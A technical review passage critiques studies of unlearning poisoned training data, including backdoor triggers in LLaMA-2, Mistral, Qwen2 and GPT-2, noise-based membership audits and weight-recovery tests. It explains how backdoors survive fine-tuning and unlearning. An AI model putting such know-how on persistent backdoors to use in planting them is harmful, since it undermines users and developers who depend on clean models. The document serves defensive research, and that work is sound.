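TICU had the smaller gap in 30 of the 45 cases, but in most cases the competing method had the lower attack success rate. Neither measure is enough on its own to judge a method. On LLaMA-2 with the sentiment task and the sentence-structure trigger, the attack worked on 5.96% of texts after NPO, compared with 19.96% after TICU. But NPO's accuracy on triggered texts was 66.89%, about 12 points below the retrained model's, while TICU's was within half a point of it. Because the task has only two classes, this suggests that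 NPO had made the trigger push reviews towards the opposite verdict from the one the attacker wanted. However, NPO's accuracy varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points.

The remaining attack success is also hard to interpret because the published table omits the same figure for the retrained models. Ordinary errors alone could produce a rate near 9%, so little or nothing of the backdoor may remain where the rate is that low. Rewriting a text into an unusual structure also makes it harder to classify, and even the retrained models got only about 73% to 81% of those texts right. TICU clearly failed on Mistral with news topics, where the structural trigger still worked on 69.07% of texts after unlearning and accuracy was almost 32 points below retraining. The rival method did equally badly in this test.

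These experiments did not start with every poisoned example known. Chapagain and colleagues used a clustering method called CUBE to find suspected poisons and estimated the trigger from them, but did not measure how many poisons CUBE missed or how many clean texts it wrongly flagged. They leave a test with the true set of poisoned examples to future work. Knowing the exact trigger might have helped where TICU failed, but the results don't show whether the failures came from bad detection or bad unlearning.

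TICU also took a lot of computation. It ran for ten epochs, with two versions of each text, while the poisoned models had trained for five. An owner with the original pretrained model and the same clean data could have fine-tuned again in half as many epochs as TICU used. TICU would save computation only if a much shorter run worked as well, or if the owner no longer had a clean model.

One published ablation is also puzzling. Removing the term that keeps the weights near the poisoned model raised attack success on Qwen2 from 9.33% to 40.93% for the rare-word trigger and news topics, although one would expect that term to protect the backdoor. Chapagain and colleagues credit the term with stabilising training and preventing trigger shifting, but shifting can't explain the rise because attack success counts only texts assigned to the attacker's original class.

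### Further training on clean text

Many owners fine-tune a language model on clean text without suspecting a backdoor. Unlearning by gradient descent (GD) is similar, since it doesn't use the poisoned examples either. Evidence that backdoors survive ordinary fine-tuning therefore counts against GD and CFk, though the new text usually differs from the original retain set. It is much less relevant to methods that use the poisoned examples, such as NPO and SCRUB.

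In the GPT-2 experiment, the backdoor outlasted about an epoch of such training. Chapagain and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2021) as evidence that attackers can design text backdoors to persist through fine-tuning. The 250-document study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as models grew, so adding more clean text to the training mixture may offer little protection. However, this finding concerns clean text mixed in with the poison, not clean training afterwards, and the study did not test an unlearning method on the poison.

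### Missing experiments

No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in a recent large language model and then given an unlearning method every poisoned example. GPT-2 dates from 2019, Rezaei and colleagues left trigger-word attacks to later research, and Chapagain and colleagues relied on detected poisons. In 2026, *Position* discussed poisoning as a test of unlearning for language models, but its evidence of failure was still the study by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

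The trigger experiments also cover only classification. A backdoor could instead make a model write insecure code or comply with harmful requests. Experimenters would then have no short list of classes to check for a shifted trigger, and would have to judge whole texts to tell whether normal behaviour had returned.

The experiments here also don't test poison introduced during pretraining. In all of them, the bad data arrived in a short, late stage of training on top of a clean pretrained model. Experimenters can therefore train a baseline with little compute, and the owner can easily go back to the clean model. If the poison was in the pretraining text, the owner may have no clean version to return to, and the model may have learned a great deal from other text after training on the poison. Approximate unlearning would be most useful in that case because retraining takes the most compute.

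Testing this on the largest models is hard because retraining a baseline is expensive, but smaller models would do for a first experiment. Researchers could pretrain a model of a few hundred million weights twice, once with a few hundred poisoned documents and once without, and then give the poisoned model and all the poisoned documents to each unlearning method. They could also vary how early the poison appears in training to see whether later clean training makes it easier or harder to remove.

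## Audits for traces that accuracy and attack tests miss

A model can recover its accuracy and stop giving the attacker's answer, yet still retain information about the deleted examples. There is also no attack to measure when the deleted data was harmless, as it usually is when people ask a company to delete their photographs. In both cases, auditors need tests that detect any trace of the forget set, whether or not it changes the model's answers.

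### Membership inference by loss

Training lowers a model's loss on the examples in its training set, so these examples tend to have lower losses than similar ones the model never saw. The simplest membership test, which Pawelczyk and colleagues take from Shokri and colleagues (2017), uses this difference. The auditor sets a loss threshold and guesses that an example was in the training data if its loss is at or below it.

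The true positive rate is the share of training pictures that the auditor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unseen pictures it flags by mistake. After perfect unlearning, the model responds to forgotten pictures as it does to unseen ones, so the two rates are equal at every threshold.

Pawelczyk and colleagues set the threshold so that the false positive rate is 1%, and report the true positive rate at that point. After perfect unlearning, the true positive rate would also be 1%, or seven or eight of 750 forgotten pictures. The threshold is strict because such a test could do more harm when an attacker can trust its individual guesses. An attacker who wrongly flags a third of all unseen pictures can't rely on any single guess, and fewer false positives would make them more confident about each picture they flag.

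### Planting noise in the training data

Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a more sensitive test, in which the auditor marks some of the training pictures in advance.

1. Choose 750 training pictures at random. To each picture *x*, add a vector ξ of *d* independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance ε². Keep the labels and store every ξ.
2. Train the model, then unlearn the 750 noisy pictures.
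3. For each one, take the original picture without the noise and compute *g*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It shows how changing each pixel would change the loss.
4. Measure how far *g* and ξ point in the same direction:

$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so *d* is 3,072.

If the model does not depend on the noise ξ, *g* can be treated as a fixed vector. The inner product ⟨*g*, ξ⟩ is then a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal with mean 0 and variance ε²‖*g*‖². Dividing it by ε‖*g*‖ gives a standard normal variable. This holds for any network, so the auditor knows the exact distribution to expect after perfect unlearning.

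If the model still depends on the noise, the values of *I* shift away from 0. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that the mean becomes positive, but their figures show negative means. A negative sign makes more sense. Training lowers the loss on the noisy picture, and for small changes

$$\ell(x+\xi)\approx\ell(x)+\langle g,\xi\rangle$$

so a lower loss at *x* + ξ than at *x* means a negative inner product. The sign matters because their stated rule flags a picture when *I* is above a threshold. With a negative mean, the auditor has to flag values below a threshold instead, or the test will catch fewer forgotten pictures than chance would.

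If the shift has size μ and the auditor looks in the right direction, the true positive rate is

$$\text{TPR}=1-\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR})-\mu\bigr)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

### Noisy gradient descent on ResNet-18

In one example, Pawelczyk and colleagues added noise with ε² = 0.32 to 750 CIFAR-10 pictures, trained a ResNet-18 and then used noisy gradient descent to unlearn the pictures. As a check, they compared the trained model's gradients with fresh noise not used in training. The mean of *I* was 0.013 and the standard deviation 1.014, as the theory predicts. With the noise used in training, the mean was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 afterwards.

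At a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.326 standard deviations from 0. The true positive rate was therefore 1 − Φ(2.326 − 0.346), or about 2.4%, before unlearning and 1 − Φ(2.326 − 0.234), or about 1.8%, afterwards. Of the 750 pictures, the auditor would flag about 18 before unlearning and 14 afterwards, compared with 7 or 8 after perfect unlearning.

These rates understate the trace because they are based on single pictures. Under perfect unlearning, the average of 750 independent values has a standard deviation of 1/√750, or 0.037. (A comment in the published pseudocode gives this average a standard deviation of 1, which is right only for a single value.) The remaining shift of 0.234 is more than six times 0.037, so an auditor who averages over the whole forget set can be almost certain that a trace remains.

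That also limits how well the method can satisfy the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning, whose ε is unrelated to the noise level here. If other runs leave a similar shift, a test on the average with a 1% false alarm rate will detect the trace almost every time. With a negligible δ, the definition's ε must be at least about 4.6 (ln 100).

### How strong the test could be

To show why the test is powerful, Pawelczyk and colleagues consider the extreme case where the gradient has memorised the noise completely (*g* = ξ). They give the mean of *I* as √(*d*/2), but their own definition gives ‖ξ‖/ε, which is about √*d* because ‖ξ‖² averages *d*ε². They seem to have divided ‖ξ‖² by √(2*d*), its standard deviation when ε = 1, instead of by the length of ξ.

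For CIFAR-10, √*d* is about 55 and √(*d*/2) about 39. The difference doesn't affect the experimental results, which use measured means. Both formulas predict that the test works better on larger inputs, and Pawelczyk and colleagues confirmed this by varying the image size between 26 × 26 and 32 × 32 pixels, though the gains diminished. The shift of 0.346 in the trained ResNet-18 is less than 1% of either limit, so the network retained only a weak trace of each noise vector.

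### Results for the other methods

The table shows the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate after unlearning 750, 1,000 or 1,250 noisy CIFAR-10 images. The last column shows test accuracy after unlearning 750 images. All figures are percentages.

| Method | 750 | 1,000 | 1,250 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | not given |
| GD | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 90.2 |
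| CFk | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 90.2 |
| EUk | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 88.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 85.0 |
| GA | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 62.1 |
| NGD | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 87.3 |
| Perfect unlearning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 89.9 |

If these are averages over eight runs, as is usual in the study, each rate in the first column has a margin of error of about 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points. 750 pictures are therefore too few to distinguish GD, CFk and EUk from no unlearning. NGD removed about 70% of the excess over 1% and lost 2.6 points of accuracy compared with retraining. GA removed over half of the excess but lost almost 28 points. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that neither SCRUB nor SSD removed the trace, but they plot those results without printing the values.

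More training helped NGD, whose rate fell from 2.0% after six epochs to 1.7% after eight and 1.5% after ten, whereas EUk's stayed at about 2.6%. NGD adds very little noise at each step, but across all the weights and about 3,850 steps (ten epochs with batches of 128), the noise can move the weights a total distance of about 0.2, or several times that with momentum.

For GPT-2, Pawelczyk and colleagues added the noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The signal was much weaker, and they reported results at a false positive rate of 10%, so perfect unlearning would give a true positive rate of 10%.

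| Method | Trace, 1.5% of reviews noisy | Accuracy | Trace, 2.5% noisy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 11.87 | not given | 14.32 | not given |
| GD | 11.93 | 88.5 | 14.36 | 88.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 11.73 | 88.4 | 14.56 | 88.9 |
| SCRUB | 11.67 | 88.2 | 13.0 | 81.8 |
| NGD | 12.13 | 88.3 | 11.0 | 81.4 |
| Perfect unlearning | 10 | 87.9 | 10 | 88.5 |

The 11.87% corresponds to a mean shift of only about 0.10, compared with 0.41 for the 2.8% on CIFAR-10. We can't use the first column to rank the methods, because there was so little trace to remove and they all ended within 0.3 points of where they started. With more noisy reviews, NGD removed about three-quarters of the excess and SCRUB almost a third, but each lost about 7 points of accuracy. The printed numbers hardly support Pawelczyk and colleagues' statement that SCRUB "fares well" against this poison on GPT-2.

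### Why the loss test misses the trace

When Pawelczyk and colleagues applied the loss threshold to the CIFAR-10 classifiers, even the original classifier passed the test before any unlearning. At low false positive rates, the test detected the 750 pictures no better than chance, although the classifier had been trained on them. Most unlearning methods also seemed to work when judged by this test, but passing it was not evidence of unlearning. An auditor should therefore always check first that a test can detect the forget set in the original model.

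The loss test is weak because a good classifier is very confident about many pictures it has never seen. A threshold low enough to exclude 99% of unseen pictures also excludes nearly all the training pictures. Some unlearning methods, such as gradient ascent, can also defeat the test directly by raising the loss on the forget set, because the test treats a high loss as evidence that a picture was not in the training data.

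The noise test avoids both problems by comparing each picture's gradient with a random vector that only the auditor knows. Preparing the poison is also faster, taking about half a minute for ResNet-18, compared with half an hour for the targeted attack and a week for the indiscriminate one. However, the auditor has to plant the noise before training, so can't use the test to check whether unlearning removed ordinary data from an existing model.

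Stronger forms of membership inference work on ordinary data. They estimate how training on a particular picture changes its loss, usually by training hundreds of extra models, some with the picture and some without it. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared their test only with the simple threshold, so their results don't show that these stronger tests would miss the trace.

### Recognising altered copies of forgotten pictures

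Ordinary, unpoisoned pictures can also leave traces. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, tested whether unlearned models still recognise slightly altered copies of pictures they were supposed to forget. On CIFAR-10, the forget set was 2,000 aeroplane pictures, and other aeroplanes stayed in the retain set. Let *m* be the unlearned model, *a* the retrained one, and *x*′ a copy of picture *x* with a little random noise. Hsu and colleagues define the residual knowledge around *x* as

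$$r(x,y)=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]}$$

They estimate both probabilities from 100 noisy copies of each image and average *r* over the forget set. If the unlearned model labels 90 copies of an aeroplane image correctly and the retrained model labels 75 correctly, *r* is 1.2. A value above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises the noisy copies more reliably than a model that never saw the original.

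GD and CFk left residual knowledge about as high as in the original model. GA and SSD pushed it below 1 even without added noise, because they had made the model worse at recognising the forgotten pictures. NGD, NegGrad+, EUk and SCRUB brought it closer to 1. At a noise level of about 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten pictures still showed residual knowledge.

Hsu and colleagues also ran a membership attack based on the model's output probabilities and measured how many epochs of training on the forget set the model needed to relearn it. "Attack misses" is the share of forgotten pictures that the attack failed to identify as training data.

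| Method | Error on forgotten pictures (%) | Attack misses (%) | Epochs to relearn | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 9.47 | 22.50 | 17.33 | 93.30 |
| GD | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 94.29 |
| CFk | 0.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 94.38 |
| EUk | 1.12 | 0.87 | 4.33 | 92.97 |
| NegGrad+ | 14.00 | 18.18 | 1.00 | 92.02 |
| SCRUB | 12.45 | 7.10 | over 30 | 92.70 |
| NGD | 10.67 | 3.70 | 20.67 | 90.70 |
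| GA | 61.37 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 85.98 |
| SSD | 66.45 | 5.12 | 7.33 | 88.59 |

The attack classified 77.5% of the forgotten pictures as training data even for the retrained model, which had never seen them. Its success rate on an unlearned model therefore has to be compared with its rate on the retrained one. NegGrad+ came fairly close to the retrained model on the first two measures, but its model relearned the forget set in one epoch, while the retrained model took about 17. SCRUB's model took longer than the retrained one, which also distinguishes it from a model that never saw the pictures.

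These results bear on the suspicion that Pawelczyk and colleagues set their learning rates too low. Hsu and colleagues ran GD for ten epochs at a rate of 0.01, ten times as high, and the model still classified every picture in the forget set correctly. Their NGD used a learning rate of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, at least 30 times that of Pawelczyk and colleagues. It nearly matched retraining on forget-set error and relearning time, but lost 2.6 points of accuracy. Similar settings might also remove more of the planted noise, but nobody appears to have tested this.

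Hsu and colleagues leave the retrained model out of their plots of the residual-knowledge ratio because its ratio to itself is exactly 1. But two models retrained from different random starts would also disagree on some pictures, so the plots should include a comparison between two such models as a control. Suppose one recognises 90% of the altered copies of a picture and the other 60%. The ratio is 1.5 or 0.67, depending on which model is the numerator, and the average of the two is 1.08. An average slightly above 1 is therefore expected even from perfect unlearning, and some of the 7% may come from ordinary variation between models. The high values for GD and CFk are more convincing because those models also made no errors on the unaltered forget set.

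Hsu and colleagues offer a proof that disagreement on altered inputs is "inevitable" even for methods that satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning. However, the probability of disagreement that the proof guarantees is at most 2δ/(1 − *e*<sup>−ε</sup>), or about 3 in 100,000 when ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The proof rules out perfect agreement, assuming that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs. The evidence that disagreement is common comes from the experiments.

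The remedy from Hsu and colleagues, RURK, trains on the retain set while raising the loss on forgotten pictures and on noisy copies of them. It kept the ratio near 1 for very small changes and pushed it below 1 for larger ones. They consider values below 1 more tolerable, but this is debatable for privacy, since a model that is unusually bad at recognising certain aeroplanes may also reveal which ones somebody asked it to forget.

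### Recovering what a model seems to have forgotten

An unlearned model may give the right answers only because its weights have moved slightly away from what it learned. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a review with new experiments, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how easily small changes to the weights bring that knowledge back. Researchers test backdoor defences in a similar way, by retuning a repaired model to see whether the backdoor returns.

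Some of the training images were "unlearnable", meaning their owners had added small perturbations to stop anyone from training a useful model on them. This amounts to indiscriminate poisoning. With one such perturbation on all the CIFAR-10 training images, a ResNet-18 scored 20.61% on clean test images, compared with 94.50% after normal training.

For the recovery test, Zhang and colleagues perturbed four of the ten classes and then unlearned one class at a time, using ten epochs of fine-tuning on the retain set, five epochs of gradient ascent, or an influence-function update, which estimates in one step how deleting the data would change the weights. The recovery attack then used gradient descent to restore accuracy on the forgotten class while keeping the weights within a fixed distance of the unlearned model's weights.

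After gradient ascent and the influence-function update, the attack restored accuracy on the forgotten class almost to its level before unlearning. It restored much less after fine-tuning. At a distance of 0.4, the fine-tuned model recovered about as little as a retrained one, and at 0.8 it recovered even less. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they unlearned clean classes. They suggest that the effect of fine-tuning lasts because it uses more data and more steps, whereas a little training on the forgotten data reverses an update that only counteracts that data.

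Fine-tuning's success here is consistent with its failure against targeted poisons and backdoors. When a whole class is missing from the retain set, every remaining picture trains the model to give that class a lower score. When Zhang and colleagues unlearned only part of a class, every method either removed the perturbed pictures less well than retraining did or harmed other data. Badly tuned fine-tuning even raised accuracy on clean versions of those pictures. Poisons usually share their labels with clean pictures, so removing them is more like unlearning part of a class.

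The distances are also hard to compare between models. A network with batch normalisation can have larger weights and still give nearly the same outputs, so moving its weights by a distance of 0.4 changes it less. Part of fine-tuning's advantage could come from these differences in weight scale.

Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy and membership inference often gave conflicting results too. A model could lose accuracy on the clean originals of perturbed pictures while a membership attack on those originals was more successful than against a retrained model. This happened most often after fine-tuning and influence-function updates.

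Another test used Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on text tasks whose data contained inserted words that made it harder to learn from properly. Retraining without one task lowered accuracy on that task from 76.08% to 66.07%, but unlearning raised it to 79.58% with gradient ascent, 79.88% with NPO and 80.68% with fine-tuning. On another task, accuracy fell after unlearning, but small changes to the weights restored it.

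### When a trace matters

The planted noise has no significant effect on the classifier's accuracy, so an owner could reasonably object that a remaining trace of it does no harm. Pawelczyk and colleagues' results support this objection. NGD removed more of the noise trace than any other method with a printed result, yet it failed to remove the targeted poison. GD removed none of the trace but recovered most of the accuracy lost to the indiscriminate attack. Because the noise test can't predict whether a backdoor still works, an owner who wants to know should test the backdoor itself.

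The trace matters if the model's owner has promised that it will be indistinguishable from one that never used the data. A regulator or a photographer could mark pictures with noise before a company trains on them, ask the company to delete them, and then check the model. Given the shift of 0.234 that NGD left, the auditor would need about 100 marked pictures for an even chance of detecting the trace at a 1% false alarm rate. The auditor would also need access to the model's gradients. A positive result would show that the pictures still influence the model, but not that anyone could reconstruct them from it.

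The measured risk is small but real for a person whose membership is sensitive, such as a patient in a hospital's training set. If half of the pictures an attacker tests were in the training data, a flagged picture in the NGD example would have about a 70% chance of being a training picture before unlearning and about 65% afterwards. But the attacker would flag only about 2% of the training pictures and would need to know the exact noise in each one, which normally only the auditors know.

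Residual knowledge matters when recognition has consequences. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves a payment system that identifies people by face or palm. If the model still recognises altered images of that customer, someone might use them to make an unauthorised payment. For an ordinary classifier, labelling forgotten aeroplanes correctly is harmless, and the retrained model did so for about 90% of them. Recovery tests matter most when other people can change the weights, as they can once a developer publishes a model.

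## Explanations and how well they are supported

Pawelczyk and colleagues hypothesize that poison is hard to unlearn for two reasons: it moves the model's weights farther than ordinary examples do, and it moves them in directions that further training on clean data can't reverse. They tested both hypotheses on linear models, whose loss has a single lowest point, so there is one set of weights that unlearning should reach. Deep networks can end training at very different weights and still behave alike, which makes distances between their weights harder to interpret.

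### How far poison moves the weights

If deleting poison requires a larger change to the weights, it will usually take more steps, and a method with a small compute budget may stop before the change is complete.

To test this, Pawelczyk and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, removed its last layer, and used the rest to turn each picture into 4,096 numbers. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on these numbers twice, once with 50,000 examples that included 384 poisons and once with the 49,616 left after removing the poisons. Then they added up the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. They did this for both indiscriminate and targeted poisons, then repeated it with 384 random clean examples in place of the poisons. The poisons shifted the weights much more than the random examples did, but the paper plots these results without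 printing the values.

The result is unsurprising, since attackers design poisons to have a large effect, while the influence of a random picture overlaps with that of thousands of similar ones. It also doesn't establish that distance makes unlearning fail, because the number of steps depends on the size of the gradient as well as the distance.

The CIFAR-10 results don't fit a simple distance explanation very well. With 1,250 indiscriminate poisons, the classifier's accuracy fell to 69.62%, and ten epochs of gradient descent (GD) recovered about 87% of the lost accuracy. With 750 poisons, accuracy fell much less, yet GD recovered only about 80% of what was lost. This evidence is indirect because lost accuracy doesn't measure distance. Distance alone also can't explain why GD undid most of the indiscriminate attack but left the targeted one in place, since both kinds of poison moved the linear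 classifier further than random examples did.

### The direction of the shift

The second hypothesis is that poison shifts the model's weights in a direction nearly orthogonal to the gradients of clean data. If so, training on the retain set would change the weights without bringing them closer to those of the retrained model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this with a linear regression on artificial data. They generated 10,000 inputs of 1,000 numbers each. The first 50 numbers in each input had a variance of 1, and the other 950 had a variance of 0.0001, so those were typically about 0.01 in size. The labels depended only on the first 50 numbers and a little noise. Half of the labels followed one linear rule and half followed another.

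A set of 1,000 poisons made by gradient canceling moved the weights by a total of about 3.3. It took 3,200 deleted clean examples that followed the second rule to produce a shift of the same size. Each poison therefore moved the weights about 3.2 times as far as one of these clean examples, which fits the first hypothesis.

Let *v* be the difference between the weights before and after perfect unlearning, and *g* the gradient of a small batch of clean data. The test measures

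$$\cos(v,g)=\frac{\langle v,g\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

which is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 or −1 when they lie along the same line. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that the cosine was small for the poisons. They plot it without printing the values, so the size of the effect is again uncertain.

A small cosine is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03 in absolute value. The two labelling rules also conflict, so no single set of weights fits all the data, and small batches keep producing large, noisy gradients in the first 50 directions even at the best fit. That noise lowers the cosine with almost any shift. Comparing the cosine for the poisons with that for an equally large shift from clean examples is therefore more informative than looking at the poisons alone.

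The choice of attack also limits the direction test as evidence. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran the test on gradient canceling, which GD mostly undid on CIFAR-10, but not on targeted poisons, which GD failed to remove.

### What least squares predicts

For linear regression, a short derivation shows which errors clean training can correct. Suppose the retain set has *n* inputs *x<sub>i</sub>* with labels *y<sub>i</sub>*, and the loss is

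$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i^{\top}\theta-y_i)^2$$

Let θ\* be the weights with the lowest loss, which are the retrained model. The gradient at any other θ is *H*(θ − θ\*), where

$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i x_i^{\top}$$

If *e<sub>t</sub>* = θ<sub>t</sub> − θ\* is the error after *t* steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, then

$$e_{t+1}=(I-\eta H)\,e_t$$

An eigenvector of *H* is a direction that *H* stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching. Here λ measures how much the clean inputs vary in that direction. The part of the error along the eigenvector is multiplied by (1 − ηλ) at every step, so after *t* steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)<sup>*t*</sup> of it remains.

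The artificial data has λ ≈ 1 in 50 directions and λ ≈ 0.0001 in the other 950. With η = 0.1, the formula gives:

| λ | Error left after 1,000 steps | Steps needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically none | 7 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | about 69,300 |
| 0 | 100% | never |

A higher learning rate helps only a little. Gradient descent becomes unstable when η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 2 here, and even η = 1 leaves 90% of the error in the weak directions after 1,000 steps.

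Retraining succeeds because it starts from weights that the poison never moved, even though it is no better than approximate unlearning at correcting errors in the weak directions. If the initial weights are near zero, they stay near zero in those directions, whereas approximate unlearning starts from the poisoned weights.

"Orthogonal" is slightly misleading here. If the whole error lies along one weak eigenvector, the clean gradient is parallel to it, but 10,000 times smaller than it would be for an equal error in a strong direction. The cosine between the gradient and the error is small when there is also some error in a strong direction. For an error of 1 in a weak direction and 0.1 in a strong one, the gradient's components are 0.0001 and 0.1, and the cosine is about 0.1. As gradient descent removes the strong part of the error, the cosine rises towards 1, but the gradient shrinks to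 almost nothing.

The same calculation suggests why accuracy can recover while a backdoor survives. An error of 1 in a weak direction changes the prediction on an ordinary input by only about 0.01, because ordinary inputs are about that size in that direction. If a trigger sets the same coordinate to 1, the prediction changes by 1. Clean training therefore leaves in place errors that do little harm on clean inputs. An indiscriminate attack has to cause errors where clean gradients are strong, which fits GD's success against gradient canceling and its failure against backdoors.

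For deep networks, the argument is only suggestive. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and 49,250 clean images with ten outputs each supply at most 492,500 gradient directions. If the network were linear in its weights, clean training would have no effect in more than 95% of directions. But a real network's gradients change as its weights change, so clean training may later affect directions it couldn't affect at first. There is also some evidence against strict orthogonality, because when Geiping and colleagues trained a network on clean data, the ordinary gradients came to oppose the attacker's chosen mistake.

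The derivation applies to GD and to the layers that CFk trains, but not to the layers that EUk resets. Noisy gradient descent adds noise in every direction, which does not shrink an error on average, though enough noise could hide it.

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, including in the weak directions. With the settings that Pawelczyk and colleagues list for GD, including momentum, it would remove only about 2% of an error in those directions in ten epochs. At a learning rate of 0.1, a common starting value for training a ResNet-18, it would remove about 85%. A ResNet may not behave this way, because batch normalisation makes its outputs less sensitive to the overall size of its weights, but the prediction is easy to test.

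### Why using the poison doesn't solve the problem

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude from the second hypothesis that unlearning must use gradients computed on the poison. Gradient ascent (GA), NegGrad+ and SCRUB already use such gradients, but they failed too.

Part of the reason is that poison gradients initially provide no new direction. Training ends close to a point where the gradient of the total loss is zero. With 49,250 clean pictures and 750 poisons, this means

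$$49{,}250\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}+750\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}\approx 0$$

so the first step of ascent on the poison goes the same way as descent on the clean pictures, and not only after gradient canceling. If clean gradients are nearly orthogonal to the required shift, poison gradients are too. The methods take different paths only after the weights have moved. The relation is approximate in practice, because training stops before the gradient is exactly zero and weight decay adds a small term.

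In least squares, the required update has an exact formula. Let *X*<sub>r</sub> and *X*<sub>f</sub> be the matrices of retained and forgotten inputs, and *y*<sub>f</sub> the labels of the forgotten ones. Then

$$\theta_{\text{retrained}}=\theta+(X_r^{\top}X_r)^{-1}\,X_f^{\top}(X_f\theta-y_f)$$

The last part, *X*<sub>f</sub><sup>⊤</sup>(*X*<sub>f</sub>θ − *y*<sub>f</sub>), is the direction of gradient ascent on the poison. The inverse matrix before it scales the components of this direction, multiplying those with eigenvalue λ = 0.0001 by 10,000 times as much as those with λ = 1. Plain ascent omits this scaling, so a step long enough to correct the components with small λ badly overshoots in those with large λ, which damages accuracy on clean data. For a network with 11 million weights, the matrix would have about 121 trillion entries, so an owner could only approximate it. The inverse doesn't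 exist if any eigenvalue is zero.

Classification adds another difficulty, because the gradient almost vanishes on examples that the model has fitted well. Take two classes, and let *m* be the score of the recorded label minus the score of the other. The model's probability for the recorded label is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>), and ascent pushes *m* down with a force of 1 − *p*. If *m* moves at a speed equal to that force, the time needed to go from *m*<sub>1</sub> down to *m*<sub>2</sub> is

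$$\int_{m_2}^{m_1}(1+e^{m})\,dm$$

Lowering the probability *p* of a poison's false label from 0.999 to 0.5 takes about 1,000 units of time, but going from 0.5 to 0.001 takes only 8. A learning rate high enough to make visible progress at the start therefore soon becomes far too high. The retrained model's *p* for a relabelled poison lies somewhere in the range that is crossed quickly, and the loss has no minimum there to stop the method. In a real network, the poisons also share weights with everything else, so overshooting affects clean pictures too. NPO, whose updates shrink once a false answer becomes unlikely, did better at restoring facts in Llama-3.

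SCRUB's student begins as an exact copy of the teacher, so the divergence between them starts at its minimum of zero, where the forget-set term has zero gradient. Something else, such as a step on the retain set, has to separate the two models before that term can push them further apart. The direction in which it pushes then depends on how they separated, not on the poison's false label. SCRUB still nearly matched retraining on swapped labels, but this starting point may help explain why its results depend so much on the settings.

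Even with better control of the step size, the method would have no target output for the poison, because the owner normally can't know what the retrained model would output without retraining. For a relabelled poison, the true label is a good guess. For a clean-label poison, the poisoned model's output is already about right, and the mistake is on the targeted test picture, which is in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Two models can agree on every training picture and still disagree on that one, so correct outputs on the training data are not enough to identify the retrained model.

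### Too little compute or the wrong direction

These causes have different consequences for an owner who could afford a longer run.

| Cause | Effect of more training | Results that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean gradients are weak in the required direction | slow improvement | GD after gradient canceling |
| Clean gradients are zero in the required direction | no improvement | GD on the targeted attack and the "Disney" backdoor |
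| The method lacks a target or a stopping point | more damage | GA on several kinds of poison |

The middle row is uncertain because a very weak gradient looks the same as a zero gradient in a short run. Continuing GD on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs or more, instead of ten, and recording the attack success rate throughout would show whether the attack fades slowly or not at all. This would take at least as much computation as retraining.

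### Backdoor removal as catastrophic forgetting

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats a backdoor as a task that a network has learned and should forget. Earlier research found that a network forgets more of an old task when the new one is similar to it. Zhu and colleagues therefore look for an unlearning task that is similar enough to the backdoor to overwrite it but has nothing in common with the clean task.

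Their theory assumes that the network is linear in its weights, so each input has a fixed gradient throughout training. Let θ<sub>0</sub> be the starting weights, θ<sub>c</sub> the weights after the clean task, θ<sub>b</sub> those after the backdoor task, and θ<sub>u</sub> those after unlearning. Removal is complete if the final model gives the same outputs as the clean model on both clean and triggered inputs. Zhu and colleagues state two conditions for the gradients of the unlearning examples:

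- They should be parallel to the backdoor shift θ<sub>b</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>, and the training should push the other way.
- They should be orthogonal to the clean shift θ<sub>c</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>.

Zhu and colleagues call these conditions necessary, but their proof doesn't establish that. For every triggered input with gradient *g*, complete removal requires only that

$$\langle g,\ \theta_u-\theta_c\rangle=0$$

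They conclude that unlearning must reverse the backdoor shift exactly, making θ<sub>u</sub> equal to θ<sub>c</sub>. Exact reversal is sufficient but not necessary, because the equation also holds if the remaining difference between θ<sub>u</sub> and θ<sub>c</sub> is orthogonal to the gradient for every triggered input.

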